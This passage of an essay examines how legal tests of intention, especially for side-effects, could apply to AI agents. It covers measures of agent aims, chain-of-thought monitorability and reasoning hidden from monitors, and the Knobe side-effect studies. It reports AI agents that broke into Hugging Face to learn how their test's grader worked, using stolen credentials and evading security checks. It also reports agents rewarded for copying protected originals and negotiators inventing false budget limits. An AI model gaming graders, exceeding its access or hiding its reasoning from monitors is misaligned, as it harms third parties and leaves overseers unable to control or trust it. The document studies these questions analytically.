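intention quotient = (*P*agent − *P*min) ÷ (*P*max − *P*min)

Agency is how much the agent's choices could change the probability of the harm. The intention quotient is 1 if the agent makes the harm as likely as it can and 0 if it makes the harm as unlikely as it can. For example, if an agent's driving could put the probability of a crash anywhere from 10% to 60%, and it drives in a way that makes the probability 50%, its agency is 0.5 and its intention quotient is 0.8. For a series of moments, Cano Córdoba averages the agency and takes a weighted average of the quotients, giving little weight to moments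 when the agent could do little.

His example is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a crossing, where a parked truck blocked the view and a puddle made the road slippery. He compares the car only with drivers that keep moving when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since a car that never moves would avoid every collision. If the agency is below 0.5, he draws no conclusion. Otherwise, a quotient of at least 0.75 counts as evidence that the car intended the collision, and a quotient of at most 0.25 counts as evidence that it did not.

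For the original collision, the quotient was 0.73 but the agency was only 0.18, so the evidence was insufficient. The program then generated variations of the events by changing how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck blocked the view. After it had analysed 21 sequences, including the original, the average agency was 0.50 and the quotient was 0.84, which was enough to conclude that the car showed evidence of intending the collision.

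Cano Córdoba had programmed this car to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. He also wrote a reckless driver that paid no attention to the pedestrian and a cautious one. In a comparison of all three, the quotient was 0.86 for the hostile driver, 0.53 for the reckless one and 0.14 for the cautious one. The method's result for the reckless driver was still inconclusive after 100 sequences. As he says, these results simply match how he designed the drivers. They show that the method can recover a known aim in a small simulation, which is much easier than finding an unknown aim in a trained network.

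The quotient doesn't distinguish between the variants of the migration case. The agent could make the erasure 99% likely or only 1% likely, so its agency is 0.98. It takes the fast plan in every variant, so its quotient is always 1. The quotient depends on how likely the agent makes the harm, not on why it chose the plan.

Cano Córdoba could distinguish the hostile driver from the reckless one because, in his simulation, a driver trying to hit the pedestrian drove differently from one ignoring her. In the migration case, a system trying to erase the records would choose the same plan as one ignoring them. To tell the two systems apart, an engineer would have to add situations in which their plans differ, such as one where a fast plan that leaves the records intact is available.

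The method also leaves out what the agent believes. Cano Córdoba imagines a car that misreads "30" on speed-limit signs as "80". By his measure, it shows evidence of intending to speed in slow areas, although it is trying to obey the limit. He defends this result by arguing that, for other road users, the car is equivalent to one that speeds on purpose. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but it is not evidence that the car aims to speed. Correcting the misreading would make this car slow down, but would not slow a car that aimed to speed.

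### Persistence under obstacles

People often work out what someone is aiming at from what he keeps trying to do when things go wrong. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay looked for this persistence in AI agents because courts treat it as a sign of intention.

In their first experiment, an agent had to build a small web server that checked users' identities. Over 50 trials, the researchers introduced problems in varying order and severity: missing software, files the agent lacked permission to use, a network port already in use, and settings that became corrupted halfway through. When a command failed, the agent tried other methods, sometimes switching to another programming language, and almost never just repeated the command. It never replaced the task with a different one, even when it gave up.

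The agent finished more often when all four problems occurred together than in the mildest trials. Gervais and Nay suggest that the worst conditions forced it to abandon its failing tools and start again, while milder ones led it to attempt small repairs. In several of the trials they counted as giving up, the agent had written a complete program that the damaged environment could not run.

In the second experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The researchers told one agent to keep the cost down, keep its terms flexible and get access to the source code, and told the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Neither had a model contract or a list of tactics. Every negotiation ended in agreement, usually in fewer than half the permitted exchanges, and the agents wrote terms that nobody had given them. They also invented budget limits and cost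 constraints to strengthen their positions.

Gervais and Nay do not name the model they tested or give its success rates in the server task. Even with no change of task in 50 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. They acknowledge that controlled experiments cannot represent every system or use. They say that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed the experiments, ran them and did the initial evaluation of the results with little human direction.

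The research also has a commercial interest behind it. *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective* presents the work with Gervais as Norm Ai's own, and the company says it is building legal infrastructure for an economy run by AI agents. Norm Ai reports "intentionality scores" that domain experts gave to Anthropic's models. The average rose from 7.39 for Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to 9.48 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The scores cover autonomy, persistence, how far the agent's behaviour invites others to rely on it, and how far the agent departs from its instructions while still pursuing an intelligible objective.

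The server experiment is reasonable evidence that the agent was aiming to build a server. But suppose that, in one trial, an agent had shut down another user's program. It might have done so to free the network port, which would make the shutdown a means, or it might have restarted the machine to load new settings, which would make the shutdown a side-effect. The agent would have persisted with the server in either case, so its persistence is evidence of some aim but does not show that a particular harm was part of that aim.

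To learn whether an agent aimed at the harm, an engineer has to obstruct the harm itself, for example by locking the other team's files. Only the agent in the used variant would then have to change its plan. It may try to unlock the files or find something else to delete, much as the agent in the server experiment changed its tools. If it doesn't pursue the records, erasing them may still have been a means, because an agent can replace one means with another. The important evidence is that locking the files disrupts its plan.

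Similarly, an agent may falsely claim to have little money in order to make the seller lower the price, or because it learned to write like human negotiators, who often say such things. Gervais and Nay call the claims strategic, which is plausible, but they did not vary whether the claims would help. They could have told the buyer that the price was fixed and only the delivery date was negotiable. If the buyer still claimed to be short of money, the claim would look more like habit.

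Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader measure. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives a system from 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions:

- Purpose: whether it keeps to a stable goal despite distractions.
- Foresight: whether it predicts the consequences of its actions and uses the predictions.
- Volition: whether it starts subtasks without being told to.
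- Temporal commitment: whether it keeps to a plan over time and after interruptions.
- Coherence: whether its steps and explanations fit together.

The average of the five scores sets the system's level, from IL0 (below 1) to IL4 (3.6 or more). In an invented example, a system that drafts contracts with little supervision averages about 3.0, which puts it in IL3. Chiappetta and Mahari would then require a lawyer to approve important clauses.

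They describe the test as a proposal that nobody has yet validated, and warn that systems might appear more organised under evaluation than they are in use. The averaging is also a problem for questions about intention, because a system with no foresight but full marks on everything else would average 3.2 and reach IL3, although it could not obliquely intend anything. The test may be useful for its purpose, deciding how closely to supervise a system, but a score for a whole system cannot show what it was aiming at in one migration.

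### What the system writes about its reasons

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. If the migration agent wrote that it would delete the files to free disk space, that would be evidence that it aimed at the deletion, though it might not settle the question. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses the written reasoning of agents that do damage during harmless computer tasks to separate harm they planned from mistakes. A tolerated harm fits neither category. In the weighed variant, the agent was neither working towards the loss nor mistaken about it.

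*Scheming in the wild* (2026) faces a similar problem with reports of AI agents that may have acted against their users' wishes. An agent that deletes files without permission might have a different objective, or it might have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. The study instructs its automatic classifier to assume an ordinary error when the evidence is unclear. This guards against false accusations, but some real cases of conflicting aims will count as errors.

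Written reasoning can also leave out what drove the choice. *Lie to Me* (2026) added hints to questions and checked whether 12 open-weight models acknowledged the hints in their reasoning. They did so only 35.5% of the time when the hint appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, and 53.9% of the time when it pressed them to agree with someone's opinion. The rate was higher for hints that involved breaking a rule, at 77.7% for information about the grading and 79.4% for information obtained unethically. Rates varied by as much as 50 percentage points between models.

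The absence of a harm from a model's written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the harm played no part in the choice. A statement that the harm was useful is better evidence that it did play a part, though a model might write this without relying on it. An engineer can check whether the model relied on the statement by removing it from the reasoning and letting the model continue. The inserted sentences in the grid experiment show that written reasoning can affect what a model does next, so this check is worth trying.

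Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind, report more favourable results in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They measured whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models did well on both measures when solving hard problems. The researchers do not claim that this would hold for a model trying to hide something.

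Even reasoning that is complete in their sense could look the same in all three variants of the migration case. In any of them, an agent could write "The fast plan takes 20 minutes and the slow one takes 70, so I will use the fast plan", which is enough for a reader to reach the same choice. In the weighed variant, this sentence would omit a drawback that the agent considered, and in the used variant it would omit how the plan saves time.

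OpenAI's reports on GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, suggest that evidence from a model's reasoning may be getting worse. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's explanation that monitorability has fallen if the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI tested this both under ordinary conditions and under conditions that encouraged the model to evade monitoring.

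OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models like Astra could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions, but that this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and reports that it breaks safety restrictions less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower rate benefits users, but it doesn't help an investigator determine why a particular harm occurred.

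Astra also uses looped transformers, which process information repeatedly inside the network before producing text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If other companies take the technique further, models might eventually do all their reasoning in a form that people cannot read. Investigators would then have to rely on experiments and the model's internal activity.

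### A test for each variant

An engineer could tell the variants of the migration case apart with two experiments on a test copy of the company's servers. She would give the agent the same instructions and information it had before the real migration.

In the first experiment, she deletes the other team's files in advance, which frees the disk space under either plan. She also adds a minute to the fast plan to break the tie in the used variant. In the second, she restores the files and the original fast plan, then offers a harmless plan that takes one minute longer than the fast one. The table shows which plan each agent would choose, with the expected score of that plan first and the next best plan's score second.

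| Agent | Files already deleted | Harmless plan available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored | Fast (79 against 30) | Fast (80 against 79) |
| Weighed | Fast (39 against −10) | Harmless (79 against 40.4) |
| Used | Slow (80 against 79) | Fast (79.5 against 79) |
| Used, with a 40-point penalty for the loss | Slow (40 against 39) | Harmless (79 against 39.9) |

The first experiment shows whether the agent was using the erasure, and the second shows whether it counted the loss against the plan. The agent in the last row does both. The engineer can also measure how heavily the agent weighs the loss by making the harmless plan slower. In the weighed variant, the agent would return to the fast plan once the harmless one took more than 39.6 minutes longer.

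A language-model agent may choose differently on different runs, so she would need to repeat each experiment many times. If the agent took the fast plan in 48 of 50 ordinary runs but in only 5 of 50 runs with the files already deleted, chance would probably not explain the difference. She should also use gaps larger than one minute, since such a small difference may not affect a real agent's choice.

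These experiments do not show whether an agent that ignored the loss had foreseen it, since it would make the same choices either way. The engineer could repeat the second experiment but warn the agent that the fast plan will erase the records. An agent that still takes the fast plan is probably indifferent to the loss. One that switches to the harmless plan may not have foreseen the loss the first time, or the warning may have changed what it cared about, as with the C-4 request.

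She may also want to know whether the agent in the used variant was aiming to free disk space or to cause the other team's loss. To test this, she could leave the files in place and put a backup on another server. An agent that needs only the space will delete the files and leave the backup alone. If the agent also searches for the backup and deletes it, though this doesn't help the migration, it was probably aiming at the loss itself.

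## What do the Identity and Inference views imply for an AI system?

On the Identity view, an agent intends a result if it has some aim and foresees the result as virtually certain. If the migration agent's aim and 99% forecast are real, it intends the erasure in all three variants. The intention is direct in the used variant and oblique in the ignored and weighed variants, but a court that held this view could find intention without knowing which variant applied.

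On the Inference view, the forecast is only evidence that the agent intended the erasure. The court still has to decide whether it did, and the choice and the forecast are the same in all three variants.

The Identity view is easier to apply to machines. The case summary *Regina v Woollin* describes intention as including virtually certain results that the defendant may not have wanted, so a court would not have to find that the agent wanted the records gone. Ashton expects crimes by algorithms to be side-effects more often than aims. If he is right, the two views can give different answers in many of the cases that reach court.

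### Objections to equating foresight with intention

The Identity view makes intention depend on how well a system predicts. Suppose another agent with a cruder model forecasts only a 60% chance of erasure and also takes the fast plan. On this view, only the agent with the better model intends the erasure. It seems odd that better forecasts should make an agent guilty of more.

But an agent with better forecasts can also avoid more harm, and it intends more harm than a worse forecaster only if it ignores those forecasts. Suppose a company runs 1,000 migrations, and the fast plan would erase somebody's records in 20 of them. An agent that forecasts a 2% chance of loss for each migration will use the fast plan every time and erase 20 sets of records without obliquely intending any of the losses. An agent that can identify the 20 dangerous migrations obliquely intends 20 losses if it uses the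 fast plan anyway. If it uses the slow plan for those 20, it intends none and loses hardly any records.

This is a good reason to judge the better predictor more severely when it goes ahead, but not to think that the two agents have different aims. It will therefore persuade only people who already accept that equal blame can settle what counts as intention.

Trivial effects cause a different problem. Running a migration warms the processor, wears the disk slightly and adds lines to a log. An agent could forecast all of these effects with near certainty, so on the Identity view it would intend them all. Someone who denies that a drinker intends his hangover is unlikely to accept that a computer intends to warm itself.

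Few agents will store a forecast about heat or wear, so the list of intended effects may be shorter than it first appears. A supporter of the Identity view can also limit the list to harms that the law prohibits, since a court considers intention only for the result specified in an offence, and warming a processor is not an offence. The limit is also practical, because an engineer can check an agent's forecasts against a list of prohibited harms and disregard the rest.

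However, the limit doesn't depend on the agent's state of mind. If legislators made it an offence to wear out shared disks, agents that had always foreseen the wear would begin to intend it, although nothing about them had changed. A supporter could reply that "intends" is just a legal label for the harms an agent must answer for. Duff avoids stretching the word by saying that people cause such harms *intentionally* without intending them.

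The most practically important objection is that developers could reduce "intent" by building systems that do not model harm. Suppose a developer removes other teams' records from her agent's predictive model. The agent still takes the fast plan and erases the records, but because it no longer predicts the loss, it does not obliquely intend it. A rule meant to discourage harm would then give her a reason to make the agent less able to avoid it.

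Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts may treat a person who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as knowing it. A courier who suspects that his parcel contains drugs cannot escape conviction just by refusing to look inside. The doctrine fits the developer if she removed the forecast because she suspected that her agent would erase records, but it does not fit the agent, which never suspected anything.

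An agent could learn a similar kind of blindness in training. If the developer penalises every run in which the agent looks up who owns some files and then deletes them anyway, the agent may learn to stop looking up the owner. An engineer could test for this by comparing how often the agent skips the check on different disks. If it skips the check equally often on every disk, it is merely careless. If it checks disks that seem empty but not disks that seem to hold other people's work, it is responding to signs of danger, much as the courier does.

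A developer could gain only so much by making an agent unable to predict harm. The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that she cannot remove the information about an effect from an agent that must be good at either causing or preventing it on request. An agent that cannot predict harm is also a worse product for any customer who wants to avoid harm, and the developer may be reckless or negligent in releasing it.

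### What going ahead reveals

The Inference view requires a reason to treat foresight of a harm as evidence that the agent aimed at it. With people, part of the reason is that most are averse to causing serious harm. When someone knows that an act will almost certainly do serious harm and does it anyway, the usual aversion has not stopped him, and one possible explanation is that he wanted the harm.

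As an invented example, suppose 1,000 technicians each learn that running a certain script will almost certainly destroy a colleague's work. Of these, 100 (10%) aim to destroy it, and 95 of them run the script. Of the other 900, only 45 (5%) run it. In total, 140 technicians run the script, so the chance that a technician who runs it aimed to destroy the work is 95 ÷ 140, or about 68%.

Now suppose there are 1,000 AI agents instead of technicians, and 100 again have the aim. This time, agents run the script 95% of the time whether they have the aim or not. Then 95 agents with the aim run it, and so do 855 without it. The chance that an agent that ran the script had the aim is 95 ÷ 950, which is still 10%.

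In general, let *p* be the starting chance of an aim, *a* the rate at which those with the aim go ahead, and *b* the rate at which those without it go ahead. Then

chance of an aim, given that the agent went ahead = *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If *a* and *b* are equal, the result is *p*, so going ahead is no evidence of an aim.

The inference fails in the ignored variant because the agent goes ahead whatever happens to the records. It also fails in the weighed variant because the penalty is too small to stop the agent. With a penalty of 60, only an agent that had some use for the erasure would take the fast plan, so the court would have good reason to look for that use if the agent went ahead.

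The inference can fail for people too. A technician who will get a large bonus for finishing early has another reason to run the script. If 60% of the technicians without the aim ran it for the bonus, the chance that someone who ran it had the aim would be only about 15%. The aircraft bomber also has another reason to act, the insurance money.

### Training a system to avoid harm

Developers try to give AI systems something like human aversion by training them to refuse harmful requests and avoid damage. The table below varies how often agents without the aim go ahead. It keeps the invented figures of a 10% starting chance that an agent has the aim and a 95% chance that an agent with the aim goes ahead.

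| Agents without the aim go ahead | Chance that an agent that went ahead had the aim |
| --- | --- |
| 95% of the time | 10% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 5% | 68% |

The leading commercial models that Shang and colleagues tested acted unsafely in 27–40% of cases where no safe option existed. If agents with no harmful aim went ahead that often, seeing an agent go ahead would raise the probability that it had a harmful aim from 10% to between 21% and 28%, far below what a criminal court would require. The comparison is rough because the rates include models that did not recognise the risk.

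Training supports the inference only if it restrains agents without the aim more than agents with it. If both kinds of agent went ahead 5% of the time after training, the chance that an agent that went ahead had the aim would stay at 10%.

The training also has to work in the situation the court is considering. A person who hates destroying a colleague's work will usually still hate it when using an unfamiliar tool, but a trained system may have learned to avoid the deletion commands that came up in training and not a migration script that has the same effect. If the system erases the records, a gap in its training may be a more likely explanation than an aim to erase them.

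An engineer can measure how often an AI system goes ahead by running it thousands of times in the same situation, which is impossible with a human defendant. But the formula needs separate rates for agents with and without the aim, so she must already have another way to tell them apart, such as deleting the files in advance. Once she has run that test on the agent in question, the result is better evidence of its aim than its foresight would be.

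### If the jury is making a moral judgement

If Norrie is right that jurors are really making a moral judgement, they need a basis for it. An essay on LawTeacher quotes his remark that Woollin leaves unanswered "the moral basis for judging someone a murderer", so each jury has to supply its own.

Jurors could make some of this judgement about a machine. They might think that erasing another team's records to save 50 minutes is worse than erasing them to keep a hospital's systems running. They could compare these choices without deciding whether either agent used the erasure as a means.

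But calling someone a murderer condemns the person as well as the choice. If an AI agent cannot be morally responsible, as Keshet argues, jurors can condemn only the people who built or used it. They might then refuse to find intention in any machine, however clearly it predicted the outcome. Or they might find intention because they blame the developer, in which case their verdict would not be about the agent's state of mind.

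### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent's task is to exploit a given flaw in a program. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they found in the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own technical report the same month.

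Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main end in the attack was to find out how this scorer worked. OpenAI says instead that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks.

The evidence that the agents wanted the scorer comes partly from 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An automated analysis found that 97 of them showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and warn that it often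 adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. But with either motive, the agents wanted information that would help them or other agents pass the test.

Breaking in was a means of getting that information, so the agents directly intended it, if they had aims at all. Before the main attack, some of them had asked for access to private datasets, and a few had received it. An agent coordinating much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. Both facts fit agents that valued breaking in only for what they might gain from it.

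The agents were probably wrong about the scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer did not review the record of the agents' work, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out. The agents still intended the break-in, because an agent's means depend on what it believes will work.

OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended" and a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test. OpenAI did not intend the break-in, but the agents could still have intended it. The break-in was also not a by-product in the sense of a side-effect, since OpenAI reports that the agents attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of their goal.

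The clean-up at Hugging Face was a side-effect of the attack, because it did nothing to help the agents pass the tests. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, and its staff worked around the clock. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets. A passage in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the customer content accessed was five datasets, which seemed to be connected with the tests. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

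The loss of privacy when an agent read a private file without permission is harder to classify. By Duff's tentative test, this loss looks inseparable from the means, because nothing could have prevented it while still letting the agent read the file.

On the Identity view, the agents obliquely intended the clean-up if they foresaw it as virtually certain. The reasoning published in August is evidence against Fortune's suggestion in July that they may not have thought of what they were doing as cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. But an agent can recognise that an attack is forbidden without predicting that Hugging Face will have to rebuild its machines.

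An agent that expected nobody to notice the attack would have had no reason to predict a clean-up. Some of the agents tried to avoid automated security checks, which suggests they thought they could prevent discovery. In that case, the clean-up was not virtually certain even if their plan succeeded, so the Law Commission's conditional wording would not cover it.

One agent showed clearer evidence of foresight. It had obtained a credential that let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It judged that doing so would carry serious ethical risks and held back, though it went on using other stolen credentials. The agent could evidently predict at least one kind of damage and treated that damage as a reason not to act. Oblique intention does not apply to that damage, because the agent avoided causing it.

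On the Inference view, joining the attack is almost no evidence that an agent aimed to harm Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Suppose that agents with no wish to harm the company joined 90% of the time. If we keep the same invented figures for the starting chance and for agents with the aim, joining raises the chance that an agent had a harmful aim only from 10% to about 10.5%.

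Training may help to explain why so few held back. OpenAI found that it had rewarded similar conduct by mistake. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing it gained access to the original and copied it, and training reinforced this. OpenAI also found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more often as one training run went on. Training of this kind weakens an agent's aversion to such conduct, which makes its decision to go ahead less informative.

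The rate of attacks also depended on the test conditions. OpenAI later found that a model's rate of attacking infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. If the rate fell from 90% to 0.9% among agents with no harmful aim, but stayed at 95% among agents with one, learning that an agent had joined an attack would raise the probability that it had a harmful aim from 10% to about 92%. If the instructions restrained both groups equally, that probability would stay at 10%. A court could not choose between these figures without knowing how the same instructions affect an agent that aims at harm.

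## Do people say that machines cause side-effects intentionally?

Lord Bridge advised English judges to leave the word "intention" undefined if they could. When they do, jurors have to use the concept they already have. If jurors ever had to decide whether an AI agent intended a side-effect, their answer would depend on how people ordinarily talk about side-effects and whether they talk about machines in the same way. Psychologists and philosophers have studied both questions, but they know far more about how people judge other people.

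### The chairman and the environment

The best-known experiment is by the American philosopher Joshua Knobe. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), he told 78 people in a Manhattan public park a story about a company chairman. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment." He wants only to make as much profit as he can, so he starts the programme, and it harms the environment. In the other version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman is equally indifferent to that.

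Knobe gave each person one version at random and asked whether the chairman had harmed (or helped) the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said he had caused it intentionally, compared with only 23% of those who read about the benefit. This difference is now called the Knobe effect, or the side-effect effect. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which rebuilds classic experiments to test how well AI can simulate the participants, also describes Knobe's second experiment, in which 42 participants read about a lieutenant whose order harmed or helped his soldiers. The figures were 77% for harm and 30% for help.

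Like the agent in the ignored variant of the migration case, the chairman foresees the effect and gives it no weight. People's answers about him fit neither of the simplest accounts of intention. If they thought that foreseeing a near-certain effect was enough to make it intentional, they would have said yes about both chairmen. If they had applied the test of failure, they would have said no about both, since the profits would have been just as large without any effect on the environment.

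Duff's account fits better: people can be blamed for harms they foresee but not praised for benefits they foresee. But Knobe asked only what the chairman did intentionally. Duff distinguishes this from what the chairman intended, so the 82% does not estimate how many jurors would find that he intended harm.

### How well the effect has replicated

The largest test so far is *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026), which gave a slightly shortened version of the story to a random sample of 2,295 people from the German population as part of a long-running national survey. In the harm version, 90.5% said that the chairman had acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% in the help version. The gap is wider than in almost any earlier study of the chairman.

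The gap was wider than average among managers and much narrower among first-generation immigrants. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues used their statistical model to predict that native German women in managerial jobs with no religious affiliation would say "intentionally" 96.6% of the time for the harm and 1.3% for the benefit. For religious men who were first-generation immigrants with young children, the predictions were 71.2% and 42.9%. Few people in the sample belonged to either group, so these figures are rough.

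An Iranian study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Measuring the replicability of the Knobe effect"), did not find the effect. Its 416 university students each read one of sixteen stories, eight about harms and eight about benefits, with 26 students per story. A gap as large as Knobe's would normally be visible even in groups this small, so group size probably does not explain the result. The choice of stories might explain it, or a cultural difference might, which would fit the weaker effect among immigrants in Germany.

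Even on the German figures, a jury could disagree. If each of twelve jurors independently had a 90.5% chance of calling the harm intentional, all twelve would initially do so only about 30% of the time. At least ten, enough for a majority verdict in England, would do so about 90% of the time.

### Moral judgement or a broken norm?

Knobe's own explanation is that moral judgement helps to shape the concept of intentional action. People normally think of an intentional act as something to blame or praise someone for, but on Knobe's view they also call the harm intentional partly because they think it is bad.

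The philosopher Richard Holton and the psychologists Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo have developed different forms of a rival explanation, which is that people respond to the violation of a norm. A chairman who knowingly harms the environment went ahead despite a reason to stop, whereas one who helps it might have complied with a norm without thinking about it. People therefore learn more about a chairman when he breaks a norm than when he complies with one.

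The two explanations often predict the same answer, because most harmful acts also break a norm. They could predict different answers when the rule is pointless. Suppose a company requires staff to keep old log files that everyone knows are worthless, and a technician who doesn't care about the rule runs a script that deletes them. People should say that he broke the rule intentionally if they are responding to the broken norm, but they have much less reason to say so if they are responding to how bad the effect is.

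Other critics think people answer as they do because they infer something extra about the chairman's state of mind, such as a hidden willingness to do harm. *Can the Knobe Effect Be Explained Away?* tested this by taking account of the desires and beliefs that participants attributed to the agent. Moral judgement still appeared to affect whether they called the side-effect intentional. Anger is another possible explanation, but *Cold Side-Effect Effect* reports that emotional reactions do not account for the influence of moral considerations. Both results favour Knobe's explanation over these alternatives, but neither rules out the explanation based on norms.

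Schmidt-Petri and colleagues doubt that any single explanation covers everybody, because some people do not show the effect and its strength varies between groups. They also found that blame does not depend entirely on whether people consider the harm intentional. On a scale from 1 to 6, people who said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally gave him an average blame rating of 5.3, while those who said the harm was not intentional still gave him 3.7.

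### A robot that pollutes the groundwater

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, compared judgements about a human, a company and a robot. They analysed answers from 513 Americans recruited online. Each person read a short story in which Jarvis manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser to increase the yield. As a side-effect, the fertiliser pollutes the local groundwater.

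Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". In the story, Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not. The story ended with either a dry season, in which the pollution was severe and many people fell ill, or a rainy one, in which the fertiliser was so diluted that nobody fell ill. These combinations made twelve versions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis had known that the groundwater would be polluted and had wanted to pollute it.

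Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered far more than what kind of agent Jarvis was. Participants thought the action was equally wrong for all three agents, and much worse if the agent knew. Overall, they attributed similar levels of knowledge and desire to all three. When the story said that Jarvis knew, the average knowledge rating was above the midpoint of the scale for every agent, and the average desire rating was below it. So people did not generally think that an agent who foresaw the pollution wanted it.

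Participants did, however, give higher ratings for desire when the agent knew about the harm than when it did not. This resembles the Inference view, since they seem to have treated foresight as some evidence of a wish to cause harm. They made the same inference about the robot as about the human, although the inference is weaker for a machine with no aversion to harm.

The results for knowledge are less informative than they appear, because the story stated outright that Jarvis knew, and participants could agree just by remembering what they had read. Stuart and Kneer treat the large difference in these ratings as a check that participants had understood the story. The experiment shows that people will accept the statement that a robot knows something, but not that they would infer this themselves from a robot's behaviour.

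### Did people mean it literally?

People often say that a car "wants" to change lanes without believing that it has desires. To find out whether participants were speaking like this, Stuart and Kneer showed them the story again with four statements about Jarvis on one screen:

- Jarvis knew he'd pollute the groundwater.
- Jarvis "knew" he'd pollute the groundwater.
- Jarvis had information that he'd pollute the groundwater.
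- Jarvis was aware that he'd pollute the groundwater.

People did not prefer the second or third statement for the robot, as they should have if they had been speaking metaphorically. Their ratings of the four statements differed little, and no more for the robot than for the human or the company. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people were unwilling to describe the robot's knowledge as merely metaphorical.

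Another possible reading is that people treated the four statements as ways of saying the same thing. Among participants who read about the robot, the correlation between ratings of "knew" with and without quotation marks was 0.968, where 1 would be a perfect match. Participants also did not have to choose between the statements, so someone who thought that the robot only had information could agree with all four. People can answer differently when asked directly whether a robot has a mind. Stuart and Kneer cite a study by Banks in which about 60% of participants said that a particular robot did not have one.

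### Less blame when the harm happens

In most versions, participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the human or the company, and the difference was clearest when people fell ill. When the robot knew about the pollution, participants also blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, because people usually blame someone more when things turn out badly.

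They suggest that once there are victims, people look for a human who can take responsibility, and so play down the robot's part. This is plausible, but they did not ask how much blame the farming company deserved, so they could not check it. The evidence is also borderline. A difference at least that large would arise by chance almost 5% of the time (*p* = 0.047), and the researchers had not predicted it. The corresponding difference for a robot that did not know was not statistically significant.

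In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, people in the United States, Japan and Germany judged the same action by either a human or a robot pilot. They rated the action about equally wrong in both cases. They held the robot less morally responsible than the human, but their average rating of the robot's responsibility was still above the midpoint of the scale.

### Asking the side-effect question about robots

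None of these ratings addresses Knobe's question, because causing an effect intentionally is different from knowing about it, wanting it or deserving blame for it. Few experiments have tested whether people say that machines cause side-effects intentionally. *You Did That on Purpose!*, a 2024 conference paper, reports one that compared a human, a humanoid robot (roughly human in shape but obviously a machine) and an android (built to look like a person). The Knobe effect appeared for the human and the android but not for the humanoid robot.

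The study suggests that the effect becomes more relevant as robots become more like humans, but this conclusion is tentative because the study included only two robots. The absence of the effect for the humanoid robot does not show that people think it cannot harm anything intentionally, since the effect would also be absent if they called both harms and benefits intentional. Existing explanations of the effect could not account for it in the android, so whatever explains judgements about the chairman may not explain judgements about machines.

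Companies are a partial comparison, since they are also agents without a human mind of their own. *The Group Knobe Effect* found that people's willingness to attribute intentions to a group was affected by whether the group's side-effect was good or bad. But a group is made up of people who have intentions, and participants may have been thinking of those people.

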